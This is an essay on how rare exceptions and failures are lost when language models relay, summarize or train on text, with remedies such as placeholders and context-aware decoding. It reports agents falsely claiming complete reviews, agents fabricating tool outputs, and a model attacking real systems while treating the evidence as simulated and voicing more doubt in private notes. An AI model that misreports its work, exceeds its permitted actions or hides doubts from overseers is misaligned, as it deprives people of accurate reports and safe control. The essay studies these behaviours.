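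The outcome changes if learners always adopt the most probable hypothesis instead of sampling. These inspectors would believe every report of "faulty", because the probability of a fault after such a report is 68%, which is more than half. Their prior would have no effect, so only writing errors would damage the message, and the eleventh inspector would still have a 67% chance of believing in the fault. But if the inspectors wrote the wrong word 15% of the time, the probability of a fault after a report of "faulty" would be only 39%. They would then ignore every such report, and the fault would disappear at the first handover. Greedy decoding has the same kind of threshold, because it always picks the most probable token.

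### A bias that one person hardly shows

A chain of learners can reveal a bias too weak to see in one person, because each learner's expectations affect the data again. Reali and Griffiths (2009), in *The evolution of frequency distributions*, taught 30 students names for six objects. Each object appeared ten times, each time with one of two words, in ratios from 0:10 to 5:5. The students then chose a word for each object ten times. Those who had seen the rarer word one, two, three or four times used it 0.9, 1.6, 3.6 and 4.7 times on average, which most people would call frequency matching. Only six of the 30 always used a single word for each object.

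Fifty students then did the same task in ten chains of five. The first student in each chain saw the same ratios as before, and each later student learned from the previous one's choices. By the fourth student, every object in every chain had only one name.

Reali and Griffiths describe the learners' prior with a number *a*. Values below 1 favor using one word nearly all the time, and values above 1 favor an even split. After seeing a word x times out of N, such a learner estimates its share on average as

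(x + a) / (N + 2a)

The value that best fitted the word chains was 0.026. A learner with that prior who has seen a word one time in ten estimates its share at 10.2%, almost exactly the share in the data. That explains why a single student appears to reproduce the frequencies in the data. Regularity builds up over the chain because choices vary by chance and the prior barely pulls them back toward an even split.

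In a third experiment, 50 other people watched ten coin flips and predicted ten more, again in ten chains of five. The first person in each chain saw nine flips land one way and one land the other. People expect coins to be fair, and in nine of the ten chains the predictions moved toward an even split, so the rare outcome became more common. The best value of *a* was 4.38, and a learner with that prior who has seen one head in ten flips estimates the share of heads at 29%. In the remaining chain, the first person saw nine tails and a head but predicted ten tails, so the next person had no sign that the coin could land heads.

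### Losing a variant by chance

A variant can also vanish when nobody has any bias against it. Imagine a learner who has seen a word once in ten and now produces ten words, each with a 10% chance of being the rare one. The rare word will be missing from all ten with probability

0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35

This loss through chance in sampling is called drift. Once a learner produces ten identical words, the next learner has no other word to reproduce, so every chain eventually settles on a single word. Each learner reproduces the observed share on average, so the rare word's average share across many chains stays at 10%. Since every chain ends with that share at either 0 or 100%, the rare word becomes the only word in 10% of chains and disappears from the other 90%.

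If the rare word dies out in nine of ten chains, that is not evidence of bias. To find a bias, researchers have to run many chains and check whether the word's average share falls below its starting value.

A larger sample protects a variant only if the variant occurs more times in it. If a word makes up ten of 100 items instead of one of ten, the chance of losing it in one step falls from 35% to 0.003%. But a single exception among 1,000 readings has a 37% chance of vanishing when someone draws 1,000 new readings in the same proportions. Drift can therefore remove exceptions from simulated data, but not from a table that a model copies row by row.

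Drift alone is too slow to explain why, in the experiment, no word chain that started with an even split still contained both words after four students. If a word has a share p, the product p(1 − p) measures the remaining variation. It is 0.25 for an even split and zero once one word has taken over. Each random draw of ten words reduces the product's average by a tenth, so after four students it would be 0.25 × 0.9⁴, or 0.164. No chain can be above 0.25, so with drift alone at least 66% of these chains would still contain both words.

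Reali and Griffiths used the coin chains as a control, but these chains can't settle this question. They show that a chain doesn't force people toward regularity. They don't show how much drift there was, because people expected a fair coin and this expectation worked against drift. Reali and Griffiths also note that chains of learners who always use their best estimate follow the same equations as the Wright-Fisher model, which biologists use for genes in small populations. The prior corresponds to mutation, which can bring back a variant that has died out.

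### What does GPT-4 expect of a coin?

If a chain ends at the learners' prior, researchers can run a chain to find out what a model expects. Zhu and Griffiths (2024) did this with GPT-4 in *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning*. The model read how many of ten coin flips had landed heads and predicted the number of heads in 100 more. A program then used the predicted share of heads to draw ten new flips for the next step. Over the 12 steps of each of 100 chains, the predicted shares moved toward 0 or 1.

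Zhu and Griffiths conclude that GPT-4's prior matches the human one, but the human chains they show for comparison come from students learning words. When people predicted coin flips, their chains moved in the opposite direction.

*Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?* (Cui and Yu, 2025) offers a simpler explanation than a model believing that most coins always land on the same side, which would be a strange belief. After seeing three heads in ten flips, a model could just multiply by ten and predict 30 heads in 100. This is the maximum-likelihood estimate, the value that makes the observed data most probable, and it uses no prior. The program's random draws would then produce drift, and every chain would end at all heads or all tails.

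The two explanations predict different results when the starting value changes. With pure drift, 30% of chains that start with three heads in ten should end at all heads, as should 70% of chains that start with seven. If the model samples from a posterior, the chains should end in the same distribution whatever their starting value. Cui and Yu ran this test on six models at a temperature of 1.

| Model | Where the coin chains ended | Did the starting value matter? |
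|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | All heads or all tails | Yes, as drift predicts |
| GPT-4o | Almost always all heads | No |
| Gemma-2-2B | Toward all tails | No |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Around half heads | No |
| Claude 3 Haiku | Around half heads | No |
| Llama-3.1-70B | Mostly low shares of heads | No |

Only GPT-4o mini behaved as if it had no prior. GPT-4o avoided predicting zero heads, so its chains could leave all tails but not all heads. Over many steps, this small tendency led nearly every chain to all heads. Cui and Yu sensibly don't interpret this as a belief that coins always land heads.

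They did not test GPT-4 itself, so drift is a plausible but unproven explanation of Zhu and Griffiths's result. Their test also can't show whether a model answers at random. A model that always added one to the number of heads and divided by 12 would be completely predictable, yet its chains would still end up independent of their starting points. Cui and Yu accept that such cases are possible and argue that they usually indicate a prior too.

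The method worked better for lifespans, where a model received a man's current age and predicted his age at death. The program drew the next man's age at random between 1 and that prediction. All the models ended up with similar distributions from every starting value. Their predictions clearly relied on prior knowledge of lifespans, because the maximum-likelihood estimate, which uses no such knowledge, is that each man will die at his current age.

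The coin results show no shared bias against rare outcomes. In a chain that starts with one head in ten flips, heads would usually disappear with GPT-4o mini, come to dominate with GPT-4o and rise to about half with the Claude models. All of these models date from 2024, and nobody seems to have repeated the test on current ones.

### Models that retell a text

In practice, most chains pass on text, and several groups have studied these with versions of the telephone game. In *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024) tracked the toxicity, positivity, difficulty and length of texts as one model after another rewrote them. Some of these properties moved toward particular values, which depended on the starting text, the instructions, the model and its size. In an example from *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (2025), a small Llama model repeatedly translated an English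 news article into Thai and back, and more distortions appeared with each round.

The instructions can affect how much information survives. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025), which examines the validity of experiments with groups of models, warns that telling models to relay a message "as accurately as possible" may artificially inflate retention. For comparison, the paper also tests 15-step chains in which GPT-3.5 Turbo only had to relay the message.

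In *Lost Before Translation*, Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026) tracked which facts were lost. They wrote a 195-word news article about a city's plan to renovate its libraries and marked 26 facts in it, such as names, dates, survey results and hedges. Gemini 3 Flash then passed the article along 100 separate chains of 100 steps each. Each prompt contained only the previous message and the instruction to "share the important parts of this information with the next AI agent."

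On average, 8.8 facts survived. Most of the loss happened in the first 20 steps, after which the messages hardly changed. The city's name survived in every chain, but dates survived only 35% of the time and the council's 6–3 vote only 30%. Quotations, percentages and hedges mostly disappeared within a few steps. Asking the model to write the last message for a human reader restored almost none of what was lost.

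The facts disappeared because the messages shrank from 195 words to about 50. The final messages were denser than the article, with about 18 of the marked facts per 100 words compared with 13. Ghafouri and Ferrara found that the model deleted information without replacing it with generic content. Deleting facts is different from altering them, such as by turning 71 into 17. The model was asked for the important parts 100 times in a row, which encouraged deletion.

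It is also unclear whether exceptions were lost more often than other facts. The article's survey found that 62% of residents supported the renovation, 27% opposed it and 11% were undecided. Ghafouri and Ferrara report the survival of all the percentages together, so we can't tell whether the figure for opponents disappeared before the figure for supporters.

Their experiment on certainty provides better evidence of convergence. They wrote ten versions of a text about artificial sweeteners and weight, ranging from "speculative" to "mathematical fact", and ran 100 chains from each. On a separate 0-to-10 scale of assertiveness, the versions initially ranged from 2.4 to 7.2. After 100 steps, the cautious texts had become more assertive and the assertive ones less so, with all ten averages around 4.4 and within 0.6 points of each other.

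This result passes Cui and Yu's test because the chains ended in almost the same place wherever they started, whereas drift would have left them scattered. The model seems to have a default level of certainty, so an unusually cautious warning and an unusually firm one would both end up sounding ordinary. It also seems to have dropped hedges from the news article while adding caution to overconfident texts, so the direction of the change depends on the source.

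In a third experiment, the text described three views on how organizations should handle personal data. By the end, an average of 0.91 views out of three remained, and only 59% of the messages still mentioned that the choice involves trade-offs. Most of the loss again came in the first 20 steps. The researchers counted a view as present if the message contained at least two of its keywords, so they may have missed views that the model had reworded.

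People who read the final messages in Ghafouri and Ferrara's experiments rated them more credible and polished than the originals, but remembered fewer facts. A reader who sees only the final message may therefore have little reason to suspect that anything is missing.

### Handing over unfinished work

An agent that takes over a task often gets a short note from the previous agent. In *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, Liu (2026) measured how much of what agents learn gets into these notes. The test used 56 small text-based games with hidden rules. In one, an agent has to set two dials to match a display of lamps and press two buttons in the right order. Eight agents played one round each, and each left a note of at most 300 characters for the next. For comparison, a single agent played all eight rounds and remembered everything.

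All six models did worse in the chain than as a single agent. The single agent's score improved with experience over that of an agent with no information, and the chain missed between 19% (GPT-6 Astra) and 48% (GPT-5.6 Luna) of that improvement. For most of the models, the chain did about as well by the eighth round as a single agent did after four. All of a game's rules could fit in 300 characters, so space was not the problem.

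Liu then changed what the agents could see. The table gives GPT-6.1 Sol's average scores (out of 5) in rounds five to eight for the ten games in which its chain had lost the most.

| What each new agent knew about earlier rounds | Score |
|---|---|
| A note based on the previous note and one round | 1.65 |
| A note of the same length based on the full record | 3.47 |
| The full record | 4.29 |
| Its own memory of every round | 4.24 |

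Giving a new agent the full record worked as well as keeping the same agent. Writing each note from the full record recovered 70% of the loss, even though the next agent still saw only 300 characters. So most of the loss came from summarizing summaries. Liu chose these ten games because they had the largest loss, which probably exaggerates the effect. But the full record also recovered about 61% of GPT-6.1 Sol's loss across all 56 games.

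When a rule was correct in one of GPT-6.1 Sol's notes, it was also correct in the next note 89% of the time. Wrong rules were fairly rare overall, though in the ten hardest games 18% of the claims in the model's later notes were false. The main problem was omission, since a rule missing from one note appeared in the next only 14% of the time.

Liu's explanation is that agents leave out observations whose importance they can't yet see. This could easily happen to exceptions. If a pump stops briefly once on each of three shifts, each operator may treat the stop as a fluke and leave it out of the handover note. Only someone who reads all three logs would then see the pattern. The exception is lost even though no operator changed a reading or preferred the usual value.

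Asking the agents to note what puzzled them did not solve the problem. With 1,500 characters per note, GPT-6.1 Sol scored 3.83 with the ordinary request and 3.49 when Liu also asked it to mark which rules it had verified and to record observations it couldn't explain. Longer notes did help, since the score with 300 characters was only 1.65, probably because they left room for raw observations that a later agent could interpret.

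The games don't show whether models favor regular rules over exceptions. Only 11 of the 323 rules that Liu checked for described exceptions. The loss did not depend on whether a rule concerned a goal, danger, mechanism, order or quantity, but this comparison leaves out the exceptions.

### Training models on models' text

Reports can also become training data. Model collapse is the loss of quality and variety that occurs when models learn from text that earlier models wrote. In *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) tested whether irregular verbs survive this process. They trained LLaMA-2-7B on 50,000 passages, mostly written by people, and had it write 50,000 new ones. They then trained a fresh copy of the original model on the new passages and repeated the process for ten generations. Because every generation started from the same original model, changes could pass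 from one generation to the next only through the text.

The share of regular forms in a set of 200 English verbs, half of them irregular, rose from 0.62 to 0.87. It rose from 0.48 to 0.70 in German and from 0.71 to 0.91 in Turkish. Mistral-7B, another small model, gave similar results in English. Rare irregular verbs changed first, with "wringed" replacing "wrung" by the third generation. The common form "went" lasted until the tenth generation, though an appendix includes "He goed to the store" among the examples from that generation.

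"Wringed" replaced "wrung", which suggests a bias toward the rule, like that of the children who say "holded". Drift between the two forms can't easily explain the change, because drift usually eliminates the rarer form, and "wrung" was presumably much more common at the start.

The rise from 0.62 to 0.87 may overstate how many verbs changed, though. It means the irregular share fell from 38% to 13%, or by about two-thirds, but Guo and colleagues report that irregular forms declined by 42.7%. Both figures can be right if the models also started using regular forms much more often, in which case some of the rise would come from the models choosing different verbs.

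The way the models generated text also contributed. Guo and colleagues normally used a temperature of 0.8 and cut off the least likely words. A higher temperature slowed the change but did not stop it, with the regular share reaching 0.92 at a temperature of 0.5 and 0.81 at 1.0.

Rare sentence patterns disappeared in much the same way. The researchers tracked 50 patterns and measured their variety by entropy. After ten generations, the rarest quarter kept 32% of its original entropy, compared with 88% for the most common quarter. Rhetorical questions were among the first to disappear, while simple subject-verb-object sentences remained.

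Filtering helped when it selected for quality. In one version, the researchers kept the 70% of passages that a larger model scored highest on whether they could answer questions, were consistent and could be summarized faithfully. The share of regular verbs then rose only to 0.71. When they kept a random 70%, it reached 0.86, almost as high as with no filter. Guo and colleagues argue that the quality filter acts like the pressure to be understood in human communication. A simpler possibility is that the larger model gave low scores to passages with odd forms such as "wringed". Such a filter would protect familiar exceptions such as "wrung" but might remove a true and surprising measurement.

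Guo and colleagues also cite Gerstgrasser and colleagues, who prevented collapse by keeping the earlier data alongside the new text. In Liu's games, too, the original record prevented losses along the chain.

These models date from 2023 and have only seven billion parameters, so the exact rates may not apply to current models. The experiment also differs greatly from ordinary reporting, because few companies train a new model only on the previous model's reports. It shows what can happen to irregular forms when a model's text completely replaces the original data.

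A simulation of word order seems to show even faster regularization. In *The Min-Max theory of language behavior*, Ring (2026) started with probabilities from GPT-2, an English-language model from 2019, which gave subject-verb order 92% and verb-subject order 8%. The simulation passed these proportions along a chain, and the minority order fell below 1% by the fifth generation and to 0.2% by the tenth.

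But GPT-2's weights were frozen, so the model could not learn from one generation to the next. If the simulation had passed on the proportions unchanged, the minority order would have stayed at 8%. The amplification therefore seems to come from how the simulation combined GPT-2's fixed preference with the previous generation's output. When Ring trained small models from scratch at each generation, both word orders stayed within about three percentage points of 50%.

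## What does this mean for findings about safety?

Findings about safety are often exceptions. A drug may help thousands of patients and injure two, or an AI system may pass nearly every test and fail one badly. Such findings are rare, usually unexpected, and contrary to the report's main result. Language models tend to broaden the main conclusions of scientific papers, and a broad conclusion can easily hide the cases that don't fit it.

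A rare failure can disappear even if nobody has any bias against it. Suppose an AI system fails in two of 1,000 test transcripts, and a reviewer reads 100 transcripts chosen at random. The chance that both failures are among the 900 unread transcripts is

(900 / 1,000) × (899 / 999) ≈ 0.81

This assumes that the reviewer recognizes every failure they read, so the real chance of missing both is higher. The reviewer would have to read about 777 transcripts to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

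Now suppose someone reads all 1,000 transcripts and describes both failures, but the description then goes through three successive summaries. If each summary keeps a given failure with a probability of 0.9, independently of the other failure and the other summaries, the chance that both reach the final reader is

(0.9³)² = 0.9⁶ ≈ 0.53

At least one of the two failures reaches the final reader 93% of the time if summaries drop them independently. But a model that omits one failure as too minor will probably omit a similar one. If every summary keeps or drops the two together, the chance that neither arrives rises from 7% to 27%. Sampling adds to these losses. If the reviewer reads only 100 transcripts and the findings then pass through three summaries, with independent losses, the final reader learns of at least one failure only 14% of the time.

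All of this can happen without regularization. Regularization would lower the 0.9 for failures but not for ordinary results. If it fell to 0.7, both failures would reach the reader only 12% of the time.

### Harms missing from medical summaries

Most of the evidence on what models leave out comes from medicine, where regulators already use models to summarize data. The FDA, the US drug regulator, announced that its AI tool Elsa can summarize adverse events (harms that occur during treatment) to support safety assessments.

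Lin, Welch and colleagues (2026), in *OmitEHR*, had Gemini 2.5 Pro summarize 25 hospital stays. They trained a separate system on past summaries to predict which details doctors would include, and used it to pick ten possible omissions from each Gemini summary. On average, at least one of two doctors judged 5.6 of the ten clinically meaningful. The doctors saw a short AI-written explanation of each detail, which may have made some details seem more important.

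*Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* also found more omissions than inventions. Ten physicians gave 147 sets of comments on AI summaries, and Lin and colleagues counted 46 omissions and 5 invented statements. One error was calling a patient's moderate heart valve narrowing severe. In *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries*, a study of 100 visits, the models also omitted relevant information, but the average error had a low potential for harm.

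Some of these omissions may be due to brevity. In *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries*, eight clinicians compared 292 pairs of summaries from a Dutch hospital without knowing who had written them. They rated the AI summaries as more concise but less complete, with a median completeness score of 4.5 out of 5, against 5 for the physicians' summaries. *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries* found the opposite with simulated records. Clinicians rated the AI summaries better at avoiding important omissions, but only 40.5% agreed that these were free of superfluous information, compared with 91.9% for the clinicians' summaries.

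These studies count omissions of all kinds, so they can't show whether models drop harms more often than other details. There is less evidence on harms specifically. Reviewers in *Summarizing clinical evidence utilizing large language models for cancer treatments* often complained that AI-written overviews lacked safety information. One overview also misreported a trial as showing that a drug combination was better tolerated than the comparison treatment. But the models sometimes cited studies that don't exist, so some of the gaps could be due to a lack of accurate information about the trials.

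*Feasibility and impact of a large language model pipeline* cites an experiment in which GPT wrote abstracts from full trial reports. These abstracts were more readable than the originals but followed the CONSORT reporting checklist much less closely. Harms are only one of the checklist's 17 items, so the overall result doesn't show whether GPT left them out. Abstracts written by people also miss many items. Even after the checklist appeared, published abstracts of surgical trials covered an average of 8.1 out of 15 items.

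*Faithful by Design* (Williams, 2026) included safety reporting among six qualities to score in summaries by GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. But the models worked from trial records with seven fields, none for adverse events, so a summary that mentioned no side effects could still be faithful to its record. One person scored just 51 pairs of outputs.

Models may find familiar harms more easily than unfamiliar ones. In *Extracting adverse event nature, severity, timelines and resulting interventions from clinical notes*, Guillot, Miao and colleagues (2026) used an early version of GPT-4 to search the records of cancer patients who had received engineered immune cells. They report that it did very well on two well-known reactions to this treatment and less consistently on other adverse events. We would expect this from a model that relies on prior knowledge, but the researchers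 also point to uneven documentation and to how rare some of the other events were.

A model can find nearly all harms when its task is to look for them. *Large Language Models for Drug-Related Adverse Events in Oncology Pharmacy*, a review, cites a comparison in which a model caught about 95% of adverse events, although only about 15% of its alarms were correct. The model mostly erred by reporting too many harms rather than omitting them. This suggests that a model that leaves a harm out of a general summary might have reported it if asked to look for harms.

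### Can a second model find what is missing?

Companies often have a second model check the first one's work. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) tested this on notes from medical consultations. They made pairs of notes that differed in one respect. In 293 pairs, one note lacked a fact that the other included, and in 202, one note had an added or altered statement. A model then read the transcript of the consultation and scored each note.

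Across eight ways of setting up the check, the model gave the flawed note the lower score in 79 to 94% of pairs with an added or altered statement, but in only 50 to 63% of pairs with an omission. Guessing would give 50%. Fox and colleagues suggest that a model can compare a false statement with the transcript, whereas an omission leaves no text to check. They also cite a study in which physicians caught omissions about as often as other errors, so the weakness may be specific to models. The work comes from a company with a commercial interest in such checks, but the gap between omissions and other errors is large.

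Checks of this kind therefore work worst on the error that matters most for a rare harm. They should work better when a model replaces the exception with something ordinary, because the replacement can be checked. Fox and colleagues describe such replacements in two of three commercial products that draft notes from recorded consultations. Some of those two products' notes on telephone calls described a physical examination, which is impossible by phone. The products had turned what patients said about their history into examination findings, perhaps because notes on ordinary visits usually contain such findings.

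### Security alerts and review reports

No study seems to have tested directly whether models leave failures out of AI safety evaluations or summaries of system logs. The closest evidence comes from models that sort security alerts or review files.

Security teams receive far more alerts than they can investigate, and most are harmless. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4.1 on 1,247 alerts, of which 225 came from a staged attack. The model could search the surrounding records before it dismissed an alert or passed it to a human analyst. The paper tested five common ways of organizing this work, and the model dismissed at least 40% of the attack alerts with each one.

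The published scores imply that, with the most accurate method, the model dismissed 91 of the 225 attack alerts but escalated only one of the 1,022 harmless ones. This looks like a strong bias toward the ordinary explanation. However, with another method the model raised 65 false alarms after reviewing its own decisions, so the balance between missed attacks and false alarms depends partly on the method.

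Empty searches seem to have made the model more likely to dismiss attack alerts. When it searched step by step and found no records, it dismissed 98.6% of them, compared with 30.3% when at least one search returned something. An empty search is good evidence of safety only if an attack would have left records in the place the model searched. Tsegai and colleagues did not assign the empty searches at random, though, so some of the difference may come from alerts that were harder to investigate.

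In *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, Canale (2026) found a similar trade-off in a simulated company. A language model removed 90% of the false alarms it examined, along with 31 to 44% of the attacks. Suppose a team starts with 100 false alarms and ten attacks, and the model removes 90 of the false alarms and four of the attacks. The share of alerts that are real rises from 9% to 38%, so the remaining list looks much better even though four attacks are missing. The model removed false alarms at more than twice the rate of attacks, so it was clearly not treating every alert as normal.

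When a model reports on a review, readers also need to know how much it examined. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to review sets of files, for example to audit a billing service for security flaws or to decide whether payment software was ready for release. They planted defects in the files and used the agents' records to check which files each had opened. They counted a file as covered if the agent had seen even one line found only in that file.

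Even by this lenient standard, the agents missed at least one file in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. In 53% of these incomplete reviews, the agent falsely claimed to have read everything, and in another 28% it did not mention that it had missed files, even though the prompts asked it to explain what it had covered. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which were among the best models of mid-2026, each opened every file in fewer than half of their runs.

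Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed the planted defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that had opened every file. Many of these defects were probably in text the agents never read, so missing them isn't regularization. But the false claim makes the omission much harder to notice. If a reviewer reads a random 100 of 1,000 transcripts and finds no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as 3%. If the reviewer claims to have read all 1,000, the reader will conclude that there were no failures.

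### Signs that the internet was real

A model can also see clear evidence of a safety problem and interpret it as normal. Anthropic's September 2026 report, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, examines four such incidents. In a set of security exercises, the prompts given to Claude models described the environment as a simulation without internet access. But a configuration error had connected the models to the internet, and they gained access to real outside systems.

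The most serious incident involved Claude Mythos 5. During the incident, the model clearly labeled only 1% of the results of its actions as signs of the real internet. It described 72% as part of a simulation and did not address the question for the other 27%. Anthropic later showed the results, one at a time, to separate copies of the model and asked whether each came from a real or a simulated system. The copies judged 79% to be real.

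This is an extreme case of regularization, defined as lost variation, because mixed evidence became almost uniform. Mythos 5 may have relied on its instructions, but the evidence should have outweighed them early in its nearly 1,900 actions. Suppose the prompt leads a model to assign a 99% probability to being in a simulation, and each realistic result is twice as likely on the real internet. After seven independent results, the odds that the internet is real are 2⁷ to 99, or a 56% chance.

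That calculation fails if the results aren't independent. A perfect copy of the internet would make them all look real, and Mythos 5 wrote that it was in "a very elaborate simulated-internet environment". Once a model assumes this, hardly any result can count as evidence that the internet it sees is real.

The gap between 79% and 1% doesn't settle the matter either. The separate copies saw neither the instruction nor the earlier actions, so either could have caused the difference. Anthropic also directly asked the copies about each result, whereas during the incident the model had to raise the question unprompted.

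Better evidence comes from how the model's answers changed over time. Anthropic paused the record at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after the model settled on a harmful plan, it acknowledged this possibility in about 88% of its answers. By action 250, the figure was about 15%, and it later fell to nearly zero. The instruction had not changed, so trust in the instruction can't explain the decline. Anthropic attributes it to the model's tendency to continue what it had started. In a related test, a reminder to stay within the task stopped the model 90% of the time when it came immediately before the next action, but only 40% of the time when it came three turns earlier.

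The other incidents don't all fit this description. An unreleased research model also concluded that it was in a simulation, but it eventually recognized a real company and stopped. Claude Opus 4.7 recognized that its target was real and wrongly assumed it had permission. It misunderstood the rules of the exercise but did not erase the evidence that the target was real.

Mythos 5's interpretation also affected later reports. In July, Anthropic wrote that the models appeared to have attacked real targets because they believed the targets were part of the simulation. In September, it said it should not have made such strong claims based only on what the models had said. An automated monitor flagged about 1% of the model's actions when it could also read the model's reasoning, and about 50% when Anthropic removed the reasoning.

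The search for incidents also had gaps. Anthropic found the first three incidents, which consisted of six runs, by having a model search about 141,000 transcripts. A random tenth of those transcripts would have had a 53% chance of including none of the six runs. The search overlooked another set of transcripts from runs with internet access, and Anthropic found the fourth incident only when it reviewed them in August. A later scan of about 481 million transcripts found no other case as serious.

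### Bias or concealment?

A model could also leave out a failure to hide it. Regularization doesn't require that motive, only an expectation about what is normal. Both can produce the same report, but if researchers change the situation, the change should affect them differently.

| What researchers compare | If the model regularizes | If the model conceals |
|---|---|---|
| Rare good news and rare bad news | It omits both about equally often | It omits mainly the bad news |
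| Common and rare failures | It keeps the common ones | It may omit both |
| A report to a supervisor and a private note | No difference | More omissions in the report |
| Readers who can and can't check the record | No difference | Fewer omissions if they can check |
| A direct question about the missing item | Often the right answer | Denial or evasion |

Omitting mainly bad news does not by itself show that a model is concealing something, because a model that learned an upbeat style from press releases would do the same. A model's denial of a failure can also mislead, because a model that never registered the failure will deny it honestly. Omissions that change with the audience or the chance of being caught are therefore stronger evidence of concealment.

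Most of the behavior measured so far doesn't look like concealment. Models that marked impossible engineering problems as "solved" often described the flaw in the same reply. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) found that when a tool failed to return a value, agents made one up or invented a reason for its absence in 10 to 25% of cases. But they reported the failure honestly when the tool's response indicated it. An agent trying to hide failures would have had at least as much reason to hide the ones it knew about.

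The agents' false claims that their reviews were complete are harder to classify. Their own records contradicted these claims, so they had the information to report accurately. They may have been trying to look thorough, or they may have used a phrase common in review reports. Smyth and colleagues deliberately measured only whether the claims were true. Repeating the test with some agents knowing that a person would compare the report with the record could help distinguish these explanations.

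In the security incidents, Anthropic found no attempt to hide what the models had done. But one other result points toward concealment. Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm in 13% of its answers to an ordinary question, but in 27% when Anthropic described the answer as a private note that no operator would read. Analyses of the model's internal activity also suggested that it may have had doubts it didn't express, but Anthropic considers these analyses inconclusive.

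Even the private answers mostly denied any harm, and Anthropic found that the wording of a question affected the answers in general. The word "private" might lead the model to speculate more. Researchers could test this by asking about something equally unexpected but harmless, once openly and once in private. If the model also admitted to that more often in private, the difference in its answers about harm would be weak evidence that it was hiding harm.

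## What keeps exceptions in a report?

The right remedy depends on where the exception gets lost. A model may miscopy a value, favor an expected value over the one in the source, explain away evidence, or leave the exception out of the final text. Telling models to copy everything exactly, including mistakes, removed about a third to a half of the errors caused by altered text. Some other measures work better because they don't depend on the model following instructions.

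### Let code handle the values

If a program copies the 177 from the table into the report, the model cannot change it. *Towards Verifiable Text Generation with Symbolic References* (Torroba Hennigen, Shen and colleagues, 2023) proposes a method called SymGen that works this way. The model receives data with named fields and writes a sentence with placeholders, such as "pressure peaked at PEAK_SYSTOLIC". A program then fills in the values.

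Using placeholders for data fields protects the values a model mentions, but the model can still leave values out. In summaries of basketball games, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 picked the right field for more than 99.5% of the placeholders. The method did not clearly help with surprising facts, though. GPT-3.5 wrote obituaries of famous scientists from data that included altered facts about their lives, and a model then answered questions about each scientist from the obituary alone. Its answers matched the data 71.8% of the time when GPT-3.5 had used placeholders and 69.1% when it had not. With two examples in the prompt, the figures were 78.6% and 79.3%, and the obituaries with placeholders lacked the answer slightly more often.

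Code also helps with calculations. One test used 200 school math problems, each with one number replaced by a large random one. GPT-4 solved 64% of them by reasoning in words and 79.5% by writing a program. On the original problems, it solved 95% either way. The replacements therefore lowered accuracy about twice as much when the model did its own arithmetic.

A program can also check numbers after the model has written them. In Solatorio's *Proof-Carrying Numbers (PCN)* (2025), the model gives each number a label that identifies a value in the source, and separate software compares the two before the reader sees them. The comparison can require an exact match or allow rounding. If the source gives economic growth as 5.7% and the model writes 6%, the number fails an exact comparison but passes one that allows rounding to whole percentages. Numbers without a label appear as unverified. Solatorio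 mentions a study in which a model sometimes "corrected" an altered drug dosage, an error that an exact comparison would catch.

The program has to use the label to compare each number with the right cell, because the usual value normally appears elsewhere in the source. If a report gives 17 for a cell that contains 71, a search of the column will find plenty of 17s and miss the error.

Comparing numbers also misses claims that contain none. *When Financial Fine-tuning Fails* (Li and Liu, 2026) sorts unsupported financial claims by how hard they are to detect. A simple pattern search can find invented sums of money such as "USD 1.3 billion". Figures such as "growth of 11%" must be compared with the source, and "maintained stable debt levels" requires someone to interpret the text. "Blood pressure remained within normal limits" also requires interpretation. Software could check it only if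 the report had to link the sentence to the readings and the limits. A program could then test whether every reading was between 90 and 140.

### Give the source more weight than the model's expectations

Context-aware decoding changes how a model chooses its next token. Shi, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Trusting Your Evidence*, give the example of an old model that answers "Two" when asked how many World Cups Argentina has won, even though the prompt lists three. Their method runs the model twice for each token, once with the source and once without it. It then favors the tokens that the source has made more likely:

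p(y) ∝ p_with(y) · [p_with(y) / p_without(y)]^α

The number α sets the strength of the adjustment, and at zero the model behaves as usual. Suppose a model gives 71 a probability of 40% and 17 a probability of 60% after reading the table, but 10% and 90% without it. With α = 1, the score for 71 is 0.4² / 0.1 = 1.6 and the score for 17 is 0.6² / 0.9 = 0.4, so the probability of 71 rises to 80%. Greedy decoding would then choose 71 instead of 17.

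Context-aware decoding can also produce false exceptions. A 71 in one cell might raise the probability of 71 for a neighboring cell that contains 17 from 10% to 20%. Context-aware decoding would raise it further, to 36%.

In the first tests, LLaMA-30B answered questions about passages in which a different name had replaced the right answer. It gave the passage's answer 37.7% of the time with the method and 9.6% without it. But *From Context-Aware to Conflict-Aware* (Jiang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that the method, at the same strength, lowered accuracy for all four models tested, in one case from 89.5% to 25.8%. These were questions that the models got wrong from memory but that a passage answered correctly. The method can also make a model stop too early or too late. One model shortened "Greenland shark" to "Greenland", and another kept copying the passage after giving the answer.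 The scoring required an exact match, so such answers were marked wrong.

*Accept or Repair* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) combines the method with a check against the source. The model first answers normally, and a program accepts the answer if it appears in the passage. Otherwise, the model tries up to two more times with contrastive decoding, the family of methods that includes context-aware decoding. The program also discards new answers that repeat the model's answer without the passage, if the passage supports a different one. The table shows average scores for six models with up to 14 billion parameters.

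| Method | Passages that contradict common knowledge | Ordinary passages | Tokens processed, relative to normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal sampling | 60.3 | 74.7 | 1.00 |
| Instruction to use only the passage | 62.5 | 74.6 | 1.03 |
| Context-aware decoding | 68.1 | 72.6 | 1.18 |
| Accept-or-Repair | 72.8 | 77.0 | 1.71 |

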